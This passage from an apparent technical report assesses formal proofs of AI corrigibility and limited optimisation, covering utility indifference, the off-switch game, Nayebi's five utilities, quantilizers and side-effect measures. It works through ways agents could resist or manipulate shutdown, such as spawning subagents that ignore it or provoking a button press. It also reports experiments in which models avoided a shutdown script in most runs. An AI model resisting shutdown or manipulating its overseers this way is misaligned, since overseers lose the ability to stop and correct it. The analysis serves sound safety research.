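Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also questions the starting point. Using a different formalism, Fox finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

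*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Wolf and colleagues, proves within its own framework that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompts can still bring it out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out how far any training method can take a given base model towards a fixed reward. Its analysis relies on an ideal "gold" reward model, which nobody has been able to specify for human values.

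### Questions for the prover

A claim of alignment with "human values" should specify whose values it means. Users, developers and bystanders often want different things, and averaging their scores can produce a standard that none of them holds. In the position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that a system trained on human feedback cannot at the same time represent diverse values closely, remain computationally feasible, and withstand attacks and changed conditions. If they are right, a prover who reports success on all three has probably defined one of them loosely. The judge should ask what rule was used to settle disagreements and whose views it overrode.

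The judge also needs to see the exact function that represents those people's values in the theorem, and the assumptions that connect the function to those values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests a simple test for values inferred from behaviour. The judge reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner, then checks whether this makes any listed assumption false. If it doesn't, the same evidence and assumptions would equally support a proof for a system that pursues the opposite of what people want.

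Someone should then test the specification by asking people who did not help write it which outputs are acceptable in new cases, and comparing their answers with J. A random sample will catch only common errors. If J is wrong in one case in 10,000, a panel that reviews 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of finding no errors, so the reviewers should also pick cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

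If a test on n random cases finds no disagreements with J, the 95% upper limit on J's error rate is about 3/n, so matching a proved bound of one in a million would take about three million judgements. People are not that consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. The bound d covers only the model's departures from J, so the prover should also report an estimate of how often J departs from what people want, which will probably be much larger than d.

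## Judging a proof of corrigibility

The specification for a proof of corrigibility only has to cover what the system does when someone tries to stop or change it, not everything people value. Partly for this reason, researchers have proved more about corrigibility than about value alignment or task minimisation. Most of their theorems concern an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so a judge has to ask what would make each theorem apply to a trained language model.

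### Five conditions for a shutdown button

The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps later versions of itself correctable. The paper then studies one small part of this, a button that shuts the agent down, and looks for a utility function U that meets five conditions:

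1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal, which a utility function U_N represents.

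In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, but that reward is hard to set. Suppose normal operation is worth 100, the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button, and the agent can give up 1 to make sure they don't. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent can expect 50 if it doesn't interfere and 99 if it does. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and it might deliberately cause damage to alarm the programmers into pressing it. If shutting down is worth 100, the agent gains nothing either way, but the right reward changes whenever the expected value of normal operation changes.

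Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S, a utility function that rewards proper shutdown, plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here E is the expected value. The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent will not give up any of U_N just to change the odds of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that this design meets condition 1 and, on a suitable reading, condition 5.

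It fails condition 4 because the correction also compensates the agent for losing the ability to shut down properly. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown command takes a little effort, which slightly lowers U_N. Leaving the feature out would greatly lower U_S, but f would rise by the same amount. The agent therefore leaves it out, no matter how little effort this saves or how bad the consequences are.

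Conditions 2 and 3 fail too, because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that the programmers would press the button.

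Later work has not fixed utility indifference. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) proves that it secures a weak form of obedience to shutdown commands, but only under added assumptions. One is that the agent can still obey whatever it did earlier. Without such assumptions, the agent may build subagents that ignore the command, which matters in practice because agents built on language models often start other agents. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that a machine that learns its goal from a person can also ignore shutdown commands.

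Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer. The proofs hold in a mathematical model of universes that contain no force strong enough to break the layer. Whether a real implementation meets that condition depends on its hardware, software and attackers, which the proofs do not cover. Applying the construction to a language model would also require a utility function to attach the layer to, and trained weights do not include one.

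### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats a person's decision to switch a machine off as evidence about what that person wants. In the game, a robot is considering an action but is uncertain about U, the action's value to the person. The robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

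Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person blocks the harmful action. Suppose instead that the person errs with probability e in either direction. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e. The robot should wait only if this exceeds 7, so e must be below 2/11, or about 18%.

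The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. The table changes only the probability of harm.

| Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot prefers to wait if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10e | No error rate |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot strictly prefers to wait for a perfectly rational person if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the person's preferences, it has no reason to wait unless the person is perfectly rational. They think not waiting is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human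 error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also shows that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

A corrigibility proof built on this game would therefore weaken as the system learned more. It would be weakest when the system was confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists conditions for the result, including calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are sufficiently rational signals of the true objective. Inferring how rational people are is difficult because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot reveal both values and rationality.

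Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to be able to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and tries to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is certain that satisfaction is the goal. Uncertainty therefore leads an agent to accept shutdown only if the agent is uncertain about the thing the programmers got wrong.

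To apply the off-switch theorem to a language model, a prover would have to show that the weights make the model choose actions by estimating their value to the user, that these estimates remain suitably uncertain throughout E, and that the model's own estimate of e stays below the threshold. Measuring how often real supervisors make mistakes would not be enough, because the decision of the theorem's robot depends on its own estimate of that rate.

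### Interruptions during training

An agent that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a kill switch is technically easy, but training an agent that does not learn to avoid deactivation is hard. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines this property and proves which learning algorithms have it.

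Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a corridor for a reward of 10 or take a longer route for 8. Half the time, an operator in the corridor overrides the robot's next action and makes it stop, so it earns nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, values each step using the action the robot actually takes next, so it values entering the corridor at (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and the robot learns to take the longer route. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the best action available next, even when the operator overrides it. It values entering the corridor at 10, so the robot keeps using the corridor.

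Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also showed how to give this property to ideal agents, which no computer could run, in deterministic environments that a program could simulate. Experiments fit the view that the algorithm is what matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) reports training several kinds of agent ten times each, for 10 million steps a run, in a small world with an off switch. In all ten runs, agents of the same kind made the same first choice, either to approach a particular button or to move away from it.

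The guarantee is narrow. *The Veto Variable* describes it as specific to the algorithm and asymptotic, meaning it concerns what the agent would learn with unlimited training. Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which learn from the actions the model actually took, and those methods would need their own proof. A language model can also get information about shutdown from its training text or its prompt, and a theorem about learning from interruptions does not cover a model that infers from an email that someone plans to replace it.

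### Thornley's theorem and his proposal

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out general conditions under which an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. Under these conditions, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes, treats outcomes it is indifferent between as interchangeable, and plans by working backwards from the end. It cares about interfering with the button only because of what happens as a result.

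Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Since an agent can achieve most goals more easily while it is running, the theorem suggests that many competent agents would resist shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it describes the important cases. He gives the example of his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes cares about not disobeying them. Such an agent violates the assumption that interference does not matter in itself. Thorstad's argument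 shows that resistance is not inevitable, but anyone trying to prove that a particular model will comply would still have to establish that the model respects people's wishes, which the argument assumes.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). The paper considers an agent that reaches a situation unlike any in training and can either shut down or move among n states that it could keep returning to. If the agent values the future nearly as much as the present, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine. Reading this fraction as a probability assumes that training makes all those goals equally likely. Thorstad replies that models apply what they learned to new cases, so one trained not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal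 an albino snake.

Thornley's own proposal is to remove part of what makes an agent want to keep running. The agent would prefer one possible future to another only if both were the same length. It could prefer earning 10 in an hour to earning 5 in an hour, but it would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, whatever it could earn in each.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Stepping on a button gives the agent more time. The researchers scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the run's length, which is highest when all available lengths are equally likely. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 bit and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness is the number of coins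 collected divided by the most possible in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths the agent chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes an agent collect less reward. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. Both have perfect Usefulness scores, because the measure compares only runs of the same length. The scores are also a weak safety specification. In a grid with two lengths, a perfectly neutral agent still presses the shutdown-delay button in half of its runs, so a proof of maximal Neutrality would not show that the agent leaves the button alone. For a language model, a prover would have to define the length of a run, show that the model has no preference between different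 lengths throughout E, and then show that this keeps the model from resisting shutdown in the situations that matter.

### Nayebi's five utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the most ambitious claim in this literature. The latest version, from February 2026, claims to give the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Nayebi uses a version of the game in which neither the agent nor the person sees the whole situation, and the agent can send the person messages. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, or "heads". The weights below are this report's own example and satisfy the theorem's conditions when task utility lies between −1 and 1.

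| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing; down to −1 as the difference grows | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true of the situation and the agent's observations; −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if the action leaves a chosen set of other goals as achievable as before; down to −1 otherwise | 3 |
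| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | 1 |

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain lower in the table can make up for a loss of deference, truthfulness or caution. Nayebi's condition for deference is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where α₁ to α₅ are the weights from top to bottom. With the example weights and B = 1, this becomes 7 > 4 + 1.5 + 1. Two similar conditions protect truthfulness and caution.

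The main step of the proof is simple arithmetic. An agent that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 even if everything else goes badly, and an agent that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 even if everything else goes well, so waiting always scores higher. The conclusion, Theorem 1, is that every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, causes minimal side effects and, within those limits, pursues the task.

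This argument does not depend on how rational the person is, which is an advantage over the original off-switch game. The 18% threshold no longer applies because the agent gets its reward for waiting whether or not the person decides well. The result largely follows from rewarding the desired behaviour, but Nayebi shows which rewards are sufficient and how large the gaps between them must be.

Corrigibility in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and an inattentive person approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent does harm every time. To prove that people benefit on balance, Nayebi has to assume that the person always switches the agent off when continuing is worse in expectation, and that shutting down at the start would not be harmful.

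The truthfulness requirement also leaves room for manipulation. In the last step of the proof, the optimal agent takes the true messages with the least impact and picks the one with the highest expected task utility after the person responds. It therefore chooses what to say partly for its effect on the person's decision. Nayebi answers that the caution utility blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes, but this depends on the designer choosing the right set of other goals to protect. Soares and colleagues had warned that if an agent has a reason to influence its programmers, penalising deception leads it to look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception does not cover.

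Nayebi motivates the separate utilities with an impossibility result. No agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five conditions in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to overwrite its reward with a higher one, and disasters that its reward function scores as positive. But Nayebi's weighted sum is also a single number. Theorem 1 avoids the impossibility result partly because its one-round game ends before the agent could benefit from overwriting its reward. Anyone applying the theorem has to make sure the real system cannot tamper with the scores it maximises.

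### Errors and longer runs

Real systems only approximate their objectives. Theorem 2 covers a single round in which the learned total utility is off by at most ε_model and the agent's plan falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the example weights, C is about 2.3. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a million would require the learned utility to be accurate to about one part in ten million, even with perfect planning.

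This accuracy has to hold in the worst case. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but both theorems limit the largest error over all histories.

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds and to agents that create other agents. It deals with condition 4 by defining the "spawn" action so that every new agent inherits the same five utilities. This design rule is sensible, but it assumes the property that Soares and colleagues found hard to obtain. For a language model that can write and run arbitrary code, someone would have to enforce the rule and prove that the enforcement works.

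The theorem also assumes that the agent cares very little about the future. In its discounted sum, a reward one round later counts for γ times as much. The gaps have to exceed a term that grows with γ and with the sum of the weights. In an appendix to an earlier version, Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3. But the appendix covers raising only one weight at a time, and the designer has to raise others too to keep the weights in order. No choice of weights meets all the conditions unless γ is below 1/11. Reinforcement learning often uses values around 0.99. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards for higher values of γ, but does not prove that the gaps would still be large enough.

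The bound on failure is proportional to the error, as Nayebi stresses, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.09, the multiplier for ten rounds is about 2.8 billion. The other bounds in Theorem 3 are weak as well:

- **Loss of control.** A "control meter" runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Provided the agent commits none of the listed failures, the chance that the meter passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ close to 1 and ten rounds, this is about 95%, so the theorem rules out very little.
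- **Net benefit.** The condition for a positive guarantee is that the worst expected task utility in any safe round is at least B. But B is also the maximum, so every safe round would have to be perfect. In that case, the formula for the permitted error gives zero.

One line of the earlier version's proof also does not follow from the lines before it. Nayebi compares an agent that sometimes makes an unsafe move with one that waits instead, and subtracts a worst-case allowance for the effect on later rounds. The proof first uses the full allowance, then a few lines later multiplies it by the probability of the unsafe move, which makes it smaller. This is easy to fix by using the smaller allowance throughout, which is correct because replacing the move changes later rounds only in runs where the agent would have made it. The error does not invalidate the theorem, but a proof assistant would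 have rejected the argument as written.

In the comments on Nayebi's own summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a reader raised a different worry about long runs. The reader argued that an agent with strictly ordered priorities would spend all its effort on tiny improvements to the top one, unless it was certain about that priority or looked only a short way ahead. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities test a single step, so waiting satisfies deference immediately, whatever happens later. The reader agreed that the formalism achieves this, but thought it would be hard to build an actual AI that was short-sighted in the right way. Nayebi's reply also suggests that a better Theorem 3 may be possible, because the existing proof allows for the worst case in later rounds and does not use the one-step structure.

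### Altered agents and limited horizons

Nayebi also proves that once an attacker has altered an agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, across all agents and environments. The proof follows the same pattern as that of Alfonseca and colleagues, and Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult the records of oversight methods such as debate. These results don't rule out a proof about the original agent. A developer who has one can refuse to run any copy whose weights differ from those in the proof, which is easy to check by comparing the files.

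For altered agents, Nayebi recommends checking only a limited number of steps, H. He calls an agent safe if it has zero probability of misbehaving within H steps. He says a randomised algorithm can decide this in a reasonable time, and that the check can keep the weights and user data private. If correct, this would be very useful, because an operator could certify an agent for a short period and then check it again.

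The proof does not establish this. Its algorithm runs the agent many times, adds random noise for privacy and outputs "safe" if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one in four. An agent that misbehaves in one run in 100 would almost always pass, although it is unsafe by Nayebi's definition.

A better algorithm is unlikely to make the claim true. Suppose an agent picks random true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula, and misbehaves only if those values make the formula true. The agent is safe exactly when no values make the formula true. A fast way to decide whether any such agent is safe would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any formula can be true, and almost all computer scientists think that problem has no fast solution. Checking every possible run would settle the question in principle but not in practice. Repeated trials can catch agents that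 misbehave often, and can put a statistical limit on how often the others misbehave.

### Applying the theorems to a language model

Nayebi says in the 2026 version of the paper that its results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. In the earlier version, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested stand-ins for the five utilities, such as scores on factual questions for truthfulness and the probability of a stop token for deference. A developer could train a model on these stand-ins, but the theorems apply to agents whose total utility is within a known distance of the best possible, and no training method has been proven to produce such an agent.

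A prover could instead put the safeguard in the program around the model. The program would hold every action until a person approved it, and end the run if the person refused. Proving that such a program works is ordinary software verification, and the proof would hold whatever the model's weights were. It would cover condition 1 for the program's own actions, but it would not rule out the model trying to influence the approver. A model with permission to run code could also start a process elsewhere that ignored the shutdown command. These gaps correspond to conditions 2 to 4, so a proof about the program alone supports a claim of shutdown on command but not of corrigibility.

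The property also has to define what counts as a shutdown instruction. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but was still 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply.

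Thorstad attributes the high initial rates mainly to unclear instructions, since the models had a task to finish and no stated reason to stop. The experiments support that explanation for most of the models, though it doesn't easily account for Grok 4's 72%. The important point for a judge is that one sentence in the prompt can change the result so much. If a proof covers only prompts that give shutdown explicit priority, E has to include that restriction, and the developer has to make sure that every prompt in the deployed system includes the instruction.

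## Judging a proof of task minimisation

A system confined to its task may be easier to specify than an aligned one. Taylor's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a system whose task is to build a million houses. People still have to clarify what counts as a good house, but that is much less work than defining human values.

A concrete task does not by itself make a system safe. In one of Taylor's examples, a robot must put a sandwich in a room. If it simply makes one, its chance of success is 99.9%, and most of the remaining risk is that somebody switches it off. A plan that also stops people from interfering might raise the chance to 99.9999%, so a robot that maximises its chance of success would choose that plan. A specification therefore has to state how hard the system may search for better plans, which side effects count, and when it must stop.

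### Quantilizers

The clearest theorem is about how hard a system optimises. In 2015 Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions. A base distribution D defines what is ordinary by giving each action a probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that D might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of D's probability, and samples from that fraction. At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it approaches picking the best action with nonzero probability under D.

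The proof of its safety guarantee is short. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. Every other action drops to zero, except that an action at the cut-off may keep part of its probability. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Then:

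E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution D. The prover must know that the average harm of actions drawn from D is small, but need not know which actions are harmful. According to MIRI, quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of disaster. A base probability of 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01 give a bound of 10⁻⁴. A base probability of 10⁻³ and q = 0.001 give a bound of 1, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. If c measured losses in dollars, a bound of 1 could still be useful.

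The worst case occurs when the disastrous actions also have the highest expected utility. If one in a million of the trading plans in D would crash the stock market, and these are the most profitable plans, a maximiser always picks one of them, while a 0.01-quantilizer does so with a probability of 1 in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's choice to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple.

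### The base distribution

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but the rate of rare disasters is hard to measure. As with tests of a value specification, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a disaster. D also has to be safe in every situation in E, not just on average.

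The requirement that harm is never negative matters more than it seems to. Carey divides an action's true value into the utility that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part averages at least −k under D and never exceeds b, the quantilizer's true performance can fall short of its stated utility by at most:

k/q + (1 − q)b/q

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is 0.1 if b = 0 and 9.1 if b = 1. The increase is possible because hidden benefits of 1 in the ordinary 90% of actions can offset an average hidden harm of 9.1 in the top 10%, so the base distribution looks almost harmless overall. A judge should therefore ask for evidence of the base distribution's harms alone, without subtracting the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden values have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee.

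Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, the designer wanted a simulated hopping robot to move forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the ordinary agents in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game to which the theorem applied.

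A likely reason is that Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of human demonstrations. They only approximated Q, so the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q might not hold for them. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem. A prover who claims to have trained one has to establish that the inequality holds for its actual weights.

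### Repeated choices

The guarantee weakens quickly when a system makes many choices in a row, as an agent does. For example, if an agent writes a program one line at a time and D makes ten lines equally likely at each step, any particular ten-line virus has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the top-ranked line each time, so if the virus's lines rank first, it writes the virus with certainty. In general, n separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)ⁿ.

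A prover can avoid this by applying quantilization once, to complete plans that cover every contingency. The factor is then 1/q again, but the system has to compare whole plans before it starts. The prover can instead assume that the steps are independent and that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each step. This also brings the factor back to 1/q, but the assumption fails for the virus, because every line of it could be harmless on its own.

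### Language models

Best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, is close to quantilization. Software draws N replies from a model and returns the one that a second model, the reward model, scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this is open to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical replies. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy, and performance fell once N exceeded 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem on the inevitability of reward hacking and analyses the threshold at which it begins.

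Best-of-N nevertheless has a guarantee like the quantilizer's, however bad the reward model is. The harm from the chosen reply cannot exceed the total harm of all N replies, and the expected total is N times the expected harm of one reply. So if the model gives a disastrous reply to a prompt with probability 10⁻⁶, best-of-16 does so with probability at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The theorem holds for the model's unchanged weights, so nobody has to train a quantilizer. But the base distribution is now the language model itself, so the prover still has to show that the model is safe on every prompt in E. The bound also weakens over a conversation, because the worst-case factor is multiplied by 16 with each reply and reaches 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, after ten replies.

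Researchers have also tried to make the choice among the N replies safer. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies* discusses methods that penalise departures from the model's usual replies, and *From Curiosity to Caution* presents one that lowers the scores of replies whose quality is uncertain. These methods may reduce reward hacking in practice, but the factor of N still applies because it holds for any rule that picks one of the N replies.

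Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. The penalty gives much weaker protection because the divergence is an average. If fine-tuning raises the probability of one terrible reply from 10⁻¹² to 0.01 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.22. Best-of-16 can reach a divergence of about 1.8 but never makes any reply more than 16 times as likely. A proof that relies on a small KL divergence therefore needs a separate argument about rare disasters.

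*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the probability ratio itself, as a quantilizer does. It starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more likely an updated policy can make any action. Its guarantee holds on average over the whole procedure, which is weaker than a bound for each situation in E.

All these limits reduce the benefits of optimisation along with the risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that a uniform limit would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. If so, a quantilized model may fail the requirement that a modified model perform as well as the original.

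### Measures of side effects

An impact measure puts a number on side effects, so that a designer can subtract it from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of r − β·d(s; s′). Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

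d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x, and R(s; x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from s to x. If breaking a vase cuts off 50 of 100 states that the agent could otherwise reach easily, d is 0.5. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

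Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. Its penalty for action a is:

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer scales this penalty, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes shutdown can better pursue almost any goal. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats the two measures as members of one family, and the caution utility in Nayebi's corrigible agent uses a similar idea.

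Each common choice of baseline has a known failure, as Krakovna and colleagues show with these examples.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to break |
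| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It spills coffee in a car without penalty, because doing nothing would have crashed the car |

Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps to disable its off switch, and the one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If rewards shrink by a factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between staying on indefinitely and shutting down. Simulating several steps of doing nothing fixes this, but it requires an accurate world model.

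### Experiments and theorems on impact

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in gridworlds. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline led agents to take the sushi, and most versions with the inaction baseline led them to put the vase back. Stepwise inaction avoided both failures. But the researchers tuned β separately for each world to maximise a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. A good β therefore existed in these worlds, but a designer without that score may not be able to find it.

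Turner and colleagues' full method, which had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead, got the best outcome in all five of their gridworlds. A version without the model disabled its off switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that even one random goal could prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a richer game world. Random goals seem to work because damage that obstructs one goal often obstructs others, but this has been observed in games and not proved.

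The theorem in *Conservative Agency* shows that, in a finite world and under standard conditions, the agent's estimates of its penalised rewards converge to fixed values as it learns. The theorem does not bound how much damage the resulting agent does, and Krakovna and colleagues called for theoretical work on the incentives that different designs create. A judge should reject a claim that cites these papers as proof of low impact.

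A proof would have to show that d stays below some limit throughout E. For a chatbot, this requires a world model nearly as detailed as the one a proof of value alignment would need. d also depends on how the designer describes the states of the world. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that Armstrong and Levinstein stressed this dependence in 2017, when they proposed the inaction baseline.

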